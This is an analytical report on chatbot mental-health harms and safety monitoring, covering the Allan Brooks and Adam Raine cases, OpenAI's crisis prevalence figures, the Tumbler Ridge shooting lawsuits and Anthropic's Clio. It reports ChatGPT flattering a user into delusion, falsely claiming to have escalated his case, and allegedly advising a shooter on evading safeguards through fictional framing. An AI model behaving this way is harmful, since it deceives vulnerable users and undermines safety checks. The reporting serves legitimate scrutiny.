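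*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial that recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or free topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

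By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. After adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT, people who used either voice mode did somewhat better than people who typed, but the advantage faded with heavier use. The most consistent result was that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

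This last result is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). The correlation between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in socialising was stronger, at −0.22.

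Participants in the trial also used ChatGPT far less than the people in the cases that later alarmed OpenAI. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, or about 13 hours over four weeks. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a group of 981 would contain fewer than one such person on average, so the trial could not have measured psychosis, though it was reasonably well suited to measuring loneliness.

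By March 2025, OpenAI knew that intense emotional use was concentrated among a few heavy users, and it had classifiers that could easily look for such use without anyone reading private chats. It published the classifiers for others to use, but *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the company did not commit to using them on its own product.

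### Allan Brooks's transcript

Two months later Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Over three weeks ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real, that it could bring down the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took about 300 hours and exceeded a million words. Google's Gemini, a rival chatbot, helped Brooks stop believing in the discovery.

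Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the whole transcript and published an analysis of it in October 2025. He ran some of the OpenAI and MIT classifiers on parts of it. Zeff reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect this behaviour, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Zeff notes, however, that OpenAI may not have been running such classifiers on live conversations in May, so there may have been no signal at the time. OpenAI needed either to start measuring or, if it already was, to have someone receive the results.

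Adler's test shows that the classifiers would have flagged Brooks, but their usefulness as an alarm would have depended on how often they flagged other users. GPT-4o was agreeing with a great many people that spring. A rule based on these classifiers that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have produced 500,000 false alarms a week. Also checking how long each user spent talking to ChatGPT would have narrowed the search considerably, since Brooks averaged 14 hours a day.

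Brooks also tried to report the problem himself. When he realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it so, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later said the conversation had been marked for human review as a serious incident. These claims were false, because ChatGPT had no means of reporting anything to OpenAI. The company confirmed this to Adler, who had found the claims so convincing that he asked. A user who believes such assurances may see no need to complain anywhere else.

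Brooks also wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from his conversations with ChatGPT. He first received automated messages. According to Nolan, later replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, including advice on how to change ChatGPT's personalization settings, and nobody passed the case to the team responsible for user safety. A detailed complaint from an affected customer is about the best evidence a company can get, and OpenAI needed no new technology to act on this one. In response to Adler's findings, OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product treats people in distress.

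### Adam Raine and long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. He took his life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that its final messages included information about a method.

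His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August 2025. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer. It said ChatGPT might correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that broke its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its filters had failed to block some answers they should have, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting the blocking thresholds.

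The weakness in long conversations matters because the people most at risk are often those who talk longest. By October 2025 OpenAI had built a test from long conversations, choosing ones where models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It did not explain whether this was a percentage of answers or of whole conversations. If it was a percentage of answers, someone who raised the subject fifty times in such a difficult conversation could expect two or three bad replies. That month a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

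### How many users show signs of crisis

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published the first estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations show signs of a mental health crisis. It had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and good and bad answers. It had also asked outside clinicians to review them. Its safety team then analysed a sample of real conversations, using a system that flags those matching the guides' descriptions.

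| What the conversation indicated | Share of users in a week | Number of people, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI published only the percentages. Journalists used them to calculate the numbers of people, for example in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. More than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the 0.07% in the first row is about 560,000 people (800,000,000 × 0.0007). One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once.

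Each figure also covers a single week. If 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people each week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI did not publish how many of the users it flagged in one week it had also flagged before, so the yearly total can't be worked out from its figures.

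The larger uncertainty comes from the labelling. The share of users that a system flags equals

recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share).

OpenAI did not say how accurate its system was or whether it had corrected the 0.07% figure for errors. If it made no correction, and the system missed half of all real cases but raised no false alarms, the true number of people affected would be 1.1 million. If the system instead caught 90% of real cases but wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true number would be about 180,000. Random sampling would cause much less error. In a random sample of a million users, the system would flag about 700, and that count would rarely vary by more than about 50.

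Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the system mislabels only 1 harmless message in 100,000, and a single flagged message is enough to count a user. It would wrongly flag about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week, which is more than OpenAI's entire estimate of 0.07%. The error would be largest for heavy users, the people a company most needs to measure well. Phang and colleagues noticed the same bias in their study, where one triggered message was enough to label a whole conversation. OpenAI has since repeated that its estimates are uncertain and may change significantly, according to the Pulitzer Center.

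Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They argued that people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5–15% of the population, are the most vulnerable to constant validation. That estimate is compatible with OpenAI's 0.07%, since it covers everyone who might be susceptible, while OpenAI's figure covers only those who show symptoms in a given week. But it suggests that OpenAI's figure leaves out many people whom a flattering chatbot could harm.

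OpenAI's definitions may also leave people out. The company focused first on psychosis and mania, and treated isolated delusions as a less severe sign. A man who writes calmly and coherently for three weeks about a delusion involving mathematics might therefore not meet the criteria. The figure for suicidal users includes only those who show explicit indicators, so it leaves out anyone who hides their intentions. Adler has also cautioned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

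The percentages don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed. Mental illness is common, so many of ChatGPT's 800 million users will be ill for other reasons. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Psychiatrists interviewed by Columbia Magazine see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. One of them, Girgis, compares the effect of chatbots to one that clinicians already knew, in which patients sink deeper into delusions after long periods reading online material that agrees with them. He suspects that chatbots' personal replies make the effect stronger.

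To estimate the harm, a researcher would need to know what happened to users afterwards and how similar people fared without ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot begin this work because they do not have the users' conversations. To study mental health crises, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had to simulate them, using chatbots to play troubled users based on 18 publicly reported cases.

### What OpenAI added

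OpenAI made most of its changes between August and October 2025. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during very long sessions. A router, software that chooses the model for each reply, started sending sensitive parts of conversations to models that handle them better. By November, OpenAI was also searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which closed part of the gap in its monitoring.

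OpenAI may now notify a parent if its automatic system and trained reviewers find signs of possible serious self-harm by a teenager, according to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The alert shares only what is needed to protect the teenager. The parent and teenager must first link their accounts, which requires the teenager's permission, so parents won't receive alerts about a teenager who refuses or whom they never ask.

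There was no equivalent for adults. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, though it might refer imminent threats to others. The chatbot would give a suicidal adult a crisis number, and that person had to decide whether to use it. OpenAI was then considering a feature that would let users choose someone for ChatGPT to contact in severe cases.

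The company also retrained the model. It reported how much the update of 3 October improved ChatGPT in three ways.

| Measurement | Compared with | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate from live traffic | GPT-5 of August | 65% fewer bad answers | 65% fewer | about 80% fewer |
| Clinicians working with OpenAI, on hard conversations | GPT-4o | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
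| OpenAI's automated tests, share of good answers | GPT-5 of August | from 27% to 92% | from 77% to 91% | from 50% to 97% |

All three measurements show improvement, but its size depends heavily on who judged the answers and which conversations they judged. OpenAI had said that the August model gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Combined with the later 65% reduction, that would mean about 74% fewer than GPT-4o. The clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o directly, found 39% fewer. They judged difficult conversations, where progress may be slower, and they may also have been stricter.

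The automated tests probably exaggerate the gain, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). If two equally good models each failed on a random tenth of prompts, then on a test made up entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. The jump from 27% to 92% on mental health is too large to dismiss, but this effect may explain some of it. On two older self-harm tests, also made up of hard cases, the failure rate fell by a little under half.

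The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier studies also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still handled users' feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, which would end the ban dating from the Replika dispute.

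All these changes worked mainly within a single conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, which are meant to carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Clinicians advised on when the system should write a summary and how long the model should take it into account. In OpenAI's own tests, which covered cases where risk was spread across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

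An inaccurate summary may affect how ChatGPT treats a person in later chats. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The company found no meaningful difference in what users preferred in everyday chats. The summaries cover self-harm and harm to others, so they don't cover a delusion like Brooks's, which built up over weeks without any threat to anyone.

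### The lawsuits in late 2026

The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and weakened its protections against self-harm in order to keep users engaged. According to Platformer, they also allege that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to change the subject or end the chat when someone brought up self-harm. If the family can prove this last claim, some of ChatGPT's behaviour in long conversations resulted from a product decision and not only from a technical weakness. OpenAI has expressed sympathy to the family and is contesting the suit.

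Many others have sued since, including seven families in November 2025. In 2026 a mother sued, blaming ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. A court proceeding in California now combines many of the private cases.

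State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June and eight state attorneys general on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent, and say that warnings from inside the company should have alerted it to the dangers.

The courts have yet to decide these allegations. The published transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote, but plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case must also prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death, which is hard when the person was already ill or in despair. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, so their cases may depend less on what caused any one death than on what the company knew when it made those claims.

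## The Tumbler Ridge account: flagged, banned and not reported

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had been describing gun violence, and the company banned her without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the same user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) counts 27 wounded.

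When ChatGPT users began having mental health crises in early 2025, OpenAI was not routinely checking for such crises. In the Tumbler Ridge case, however, its monitoring flagged the attacker's account eight months before the attack, and staff read what she had written. The dispute is about OpenAI's decision to ban the account but not report it.

### The decision in June 2025

The best-known account of the decision is The Wall Street Journal's, which The Decoder summarizes in *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Van Rootselaar described violent scenes to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the messages to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed them. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but management decided against it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the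 Journal that the activity had not met the company's threshold for a referral to police, which is a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

A risk can be credible without being imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so anyone who judged in June that she was not about to hurt people may well have been right. A company that reports only imminent threats will rarely report someone who prepares for months, unless it keeps watching until the plan is nearly ready. Banning the account makes that harder, because the person stops writing where the company can see it or returns under another name. OpenAI acknowledged that Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account (Depner, 2026).

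OpenAI's staff had only the chats to judge from, but there were also warning signs elsewhere. The Decoder reports that she allegedly used Roblox, a gaming platform, to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall, and joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos.

In hindsight, the employees who wanted to call the police were right. But a fair judgement of the decision also depends on how many other accounts worried staff that year and had owners who hurt nobody. If there were ten, the failure to report this one looks careless, but if there were ten thousand, it looks more like an ordinary result of having to set a threshold for reporting.

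### How OpenAI reviews a flagged account

OpenAI described its process on 28 April 2026, eleven weeks after the attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers five stages.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Automated detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that recognizes copies of known material scan what users write and how they behave |
| Human review | Trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, give it low priority, act on it or pass it on |
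| In-depth investigation | For a small number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria |
| Ban | OpenAI closes the account and may close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones; the user can appeal |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others |

A case does not have to pass through every stage in order. OpenAI aims to ban a user as soon as it establishes a serious enough violation, and it does not refer most users banned for violence to law enforcement. Reviewers can decide on a ban by judging from the text whether the user broke the rules, but a referral requires them to predict what the person will do.

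OpenAI's published threshold for referring users to the police has changed less than the way OpenAI applies it. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that a "small team" reviewed users who were planning to harm others and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. In April 2026 it still required a risk to be imminent and credible, but stated that it does notify the police in such cases. It also called the referral criteria "flexible", because someone may be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

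OpenAI told the Canadian government in an open letter that, under its new practice, it would report exchanges like Van Rootselaar's, and it promised Canadian police a direct point of contact (Giansante, 2026, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*). In late February Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, had met Sam Altman, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decided whether to involve the police. At the end of May, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for meeting its commitments.

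If the letter is accurate, the change is substantial, since the same messages would now lead to a referral. But flexible criteria are hard for an outsider to check, and two reviewers may apply them differently. OpenAI could test the new practice by having some reviewers judge a set of old cases under the 2025 criteria and others judge the same cases under the current ones, then publishing how many more were referred under the current criteria. The results would also show whether the company had lowered its threshold in general or only for cases like Tumbler Ridge.

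### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI's April description does not give the number of reviewers, flagged accounts or referrals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, who used to do this work, felt as though she was reading people's diaries for a living.

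A team like this falls behind when classifiers flag conversations faster than reviewers can read them. Suppose classifiers flag 10,000 conversations a day, and 80 reviewers each work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on a conversation. Each reviewer reads 96 conversations a day, so together they read 7,680, and the backlog grows by 2,320 a day. After 30 days it contains 69,600 conversations. If the team reads in order of arrival, a conversation flagged that day will wait about nine days.

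The company can hire more people, raise the classifier's threshold or put the most urgent cases first, which helps only if the software can identify them. Hurried reviewers will make more mistakes.

Nine days is much too long for someone thinking of suicide tonight. But a shortage of reviewers does not explain the Tumbler Ridge decision, because staff read Van Rootselaar's messages and discussed them at length when they still had eight months to act.

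Human review also reduces users' privacy, even when it works well. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. But the conversations that classifiers select for them are often among the most private ones people have, and many will be false alarms. Anthropic's Clio system can find patterns across many chats without a person reading them, but sending the police to someone's home based on software alone would be reckless.

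Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people were also reading ChatGPT users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data has the duty to tell users.

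Reading chats to improve a product is separate from safety review and harder to justify as a way to protect people. The two are easy to confuse, so a user who learns that contractors read chats for product improvement may also trust the safety reviewers less.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old hospitalized by the attack, sued first. Her mother filed the claim in British Columbia in March 2026, and the family alleges in it that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of long-range planning for a mass killing and did nothing, according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In late April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on behalf of five people who died and two who were injured, Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports.

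Witnesses to the shooting filed thirty more suits around the start of September. British Columbia Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On 21 September the province itself sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. It wants money for a replacement school, mental health care and other costs of the attack, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The order would affect far more people than any payment. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on The Guardian, reports the province's central allegation that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on the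 whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. Altman has written to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he is "deeply sorry" OpenAI did not alert the police.

In dozens of motions, OpenAI first argued that the California court should dismiss the cases because they raise questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun laws and schools. It also argued that the witnesses and records are in the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). But OpenAI held one important set of records, Van Rootselaar's chat history, and Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the company had refused to share it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

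OpenAI also tried to keep the chats in the court file secret, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and an American law on stored communications. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal. She found that neither the police nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy, and that many messages were already public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making explosives and other weapons. The parties still have to settle how to handle the complete logs.

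### What the chats contain

The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) describes an amended complaint of 8 December by the husband of the murdered educational assistant. He alleges that ChatGPT wrote Van Rootselaar a series of violent stories in the months before the attack, including one in which she carries out a mass shooting in a mall. He also alleges that when she said she planned to "shoot up" the West Edmonton Mall, a real shopping centre, ChatGPT answered that it was "not turning you in" and that no one would know what she told it. OpenAI says that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that in the complete conversation ChatGPT refused to go along with her and urged her to get help.

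The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical. In November it reported, citing unnamed sources, that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she made with a 3D printer and suggested how to improve it. If these reports are right, part of the failure was in ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI could have corrected without predicting what she would do.

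In its reply, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's report.

How well ChatGPT's safeguards worked depends on how many dangerous requests it received in total. If it refused 1,800 out of 2,000, they mostly worked, but 1,800 out of 10,000 would mean they mostly failed. Even a very high refusal rate would not excuse giving useful help with a weapon once. A monitoring system should also be able to find a user whose requests the model has refused 1,800 times. The refusals support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot usually responded appropriately, but they make it harder to argue that there was little for the company to notice.

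OpenAI also disputes the plaintiffs' claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent content. The company says that after several cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the safeguards reduced what ChatGPT gave her but may also have led her to switch to a product whose maker knew nothing about her.

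### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

OpenAI's main legal defence is that the law did not require it to tell the police. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), ruling that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI argues that it has no such duty. It says the therapist's duty applies when a patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person", and that none of Van Rootselaar's messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs.

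The second point would help OpenAI even if a court compared it to a therapist. The mall Van Rootselaar allegedly named is in another province, and a warning about it would not have led anyone to guard a school in Tumbler Ridge. The plaintiffs can answer that the police did not need to know the target, because officers could have visited her. But the plaintiffs must also persuade a court that such a visit would probably have prevented the attack, and it is hard to know what officers would have found eight months earlier.

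The comparison with therapy is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge risk, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom no employee will ever meet. But ChatGPT can also write violent stories for a user, which a therapist does not do for a patient. The victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, and that claim depends on what ChatGPT did as well as on what the company failed to report. TechCrunch notes that OpenAI does not necessarily deny the chatbot's conduct in its defence.

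The lawyer Lee (2026) writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The outcome will affect other cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned.

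A ruling that OpenAI is liable because its staff saw a warning could also lead other companies to monitor less in order to reduce their own liability. A duty to report would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor.

### The case for reporting more users

Companies currently choose their own reporting thresholds and face few consequences if they choose badly. Giansante contrasts them with banks, which must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, and with health professionals, who must report patients they believe are seriously dangerous. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that cases like Tumbler Ridge expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The B.C. government (2026) has asked Ottawa for national standards with clear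 reporting thresholds.

Another argument for reporting is that the police can find out whether a person has guns at home, has threatened classmates or is already known to them. OpenAI can't check these things, so it may dismiss a case that would alarm anyone who knew them.

In Canada, banks report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, which analyses the reports and passes only some to the police. A similar body for AI companies could receive many uncertain reports while sparing users needless police visits, though more strangers would read their chats. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed a version of this idea, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations.

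### What a lower threshold costs

Future attackers are so rare that loosening the rule even slightly adds many mistaken reports. Suppose that 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million users will attack someone this year after describing violence to the chatbot, and that the company can choose between three thresholds. All the figures in the table are invented.

| What triggers a report | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports about a future attacker |
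|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit threat of violence soon | 8 of 80 | 400 | about 1 in 50 |
| Apparent intent, with no date or target | 40 of 80 | 40,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Any alarming description of violence | 64 of 80 | 800,000 | about 1 in 12,500 |

Even the loosest rule wrongly reports only one user in a thousand. Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one identifies 32 more attackers but also reports 39,600 more people who would have hurt nobody, or about 1,240 for each additional attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest one reports nearly 32,000 such people for each additional attacker. Reporting an attacker does not always prevent the attack. If the police stopped one in four of the additional attackers, moving to the middle rule would mean about 5,000 mistaken reports for each attack prevented.

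At five hours per report, the middle rule would occupy about 100 full-time officers worldwide. The more serious objection may be the harm to the 40,000 people reported, among them novelists, frightened teenagers and people with violent thoughts they would never act on. Some would have a tense encounter with armed officers, which can itself be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

OpenAI faced a narrower choice in June 2025, because classifiers and reviewers had already singled out Van Rootselaar's account. Suppose staff seriously debate reporting 500 accounts a year and one of those users goes on to kill. Reporting all 500 would mean 499 mistaken reports. Many people would think that worthwhile, but far fewer would if there were 50,000 such accounts.

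Mistaken reports would also change how other people behave. Corley wrote that Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor struggling with mental health problems. Many such users are a danger to nobody and may have no one else to tell. If they expect a confession to bring the police, some will stop confiding or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. No one has measured how many would, but the effect would be strongest among the people a company most wants to reach. Warning a friend or relative would be less drastic, and in April OpenAI said that its trusted contact feature for adults would arrive soon. But a friend or relative may be unable to stop someone violent.

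### Geist's proposal for transparency

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist opposes a lower threshold. He distinguishes rules about what a chatbot may say from rules that make companies watch what their users say. The second kind, he argues, would encourage corporate surveillance and could expose users to police investigations "or worse". Such rules would also be hard to confine to chatbots, since technology companies carry nearly everything people write, including emails and text messages.

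Geist accepts that reporting the account would have been better than banning it, but thinks it fairer to judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. He notes that Solomon had to summon the company's executives to learn what its safety policies were. He would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and to report each year how many disclosures they make to governments and police. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

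Transparency alone would not have led anyone to report Van Rootselaar. A company can publish a poor threshold and follow it, and Giansante's objection that companies face no consequences for getting it wrong would still apply. But nobody can set a sensible legal threshold without the real values of the numbers invented for the calculations above. Annual totals of referrals would supply only one of them. Companies would also have to publish how many accounts they investigated and decided not to refer, and the police would have to tell them how many referrals concerned a real danger.

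## Clio: Anthropic's system for finding patterns without reading chats

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the Tumbler Ridge account but missed users who were losing touch with reality, because it was not designed to detect them. In December 2024, Anthropic announced Clio, a system designed to find problems that nobody has thought to look for. Clio sorts large numbers of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into groups with similar content, and shows analysts a description of each group instead of the conversations. Anthropic renamed Clio Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

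Safety teams usually work from the top down, using tools that flag chosen keywords or the kinds of misuse they expect, as Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) explains. Clio works from the bottom up, sorting conversations into whatever categories emerge from them. There are far too many chats for people to do this by reading. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) analysed one million conversations, which would take 40 people a year to read at five minutes each.

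### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose Marta, a nurse in Leeds, writes to Claude in Portuguese. Her landlord, Peter Holt, is keeping £900 of her deposit because of a stain that was there when she moved in. She asks for a letter demanding the money back, then asks Claude to make it firmer.

Clio first records attributes of the conversation, called facets. Ordinary software counts the turns, while a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the original version) reads the conversation and answers set questions to fill in most other facets. It records the language as Portuguese and rates the conversation 1 on a concern scale of 1 to 5. It also summarises the user's request in at most two English sentences, leaving out names, places and other proper nouns. Marta's request becomes "draft a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit withheld over a disputed stain".

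A second program turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions even if they share few words. Marta's is close to "recover money from a letting agent" and far from "fix a bug in a website". The program receives only the summary, so anything the summary leaves out doesn't affect the conversation's position.

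Clio then groups the positions by k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The procedure starts with k provisional centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until little changes. Each round reduces the sum

Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the position of summary i and μᵢ is the centre of its group. With two numbers per summary instead of 768, Marta's might be at (0.9, 0.1) and two provisional centres at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Her squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 from the first and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 from the second, so she joins the first group. If its only other member is at (0.7, 0.3), the centre moves to (0.8, 0.2), halfway between them.

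Anthropic uses more clusters for larger samples, sometimes many thousands. It keeps the exact numbers secret because they would help spammers work out how much traffic they could send without forming a visible cluster.

For each cluster, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside. It writes a name and a two-sentence description that fit the summaries inside the cluster but not the ones outside. Marta's cluster might be called "Draft letters disputing deductions from rental deposits".

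Because a run can produce thousands of clusters, Clio arranges them in levels. It embeds each cluster's name and description, groups neighbouring clusters into batches of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each batch. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best one, and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of categories. Marta's cluster might go under "Help tenants with housing problems", which goes under "Give legal and financial guidance".

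An analyst can browse the result as a tree or a map, and colour the map by another facet, such as language or how often Claude refused. The analyst can learn that many people want help with deposits and that an unusual share of them write in Portuguese. But the clusters describe what users asked for, so they don't show whether Claude's letters cite the right law. To find that out, someone would have to think of adding a question about Claude's answers.

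### Privacy without a guarantee

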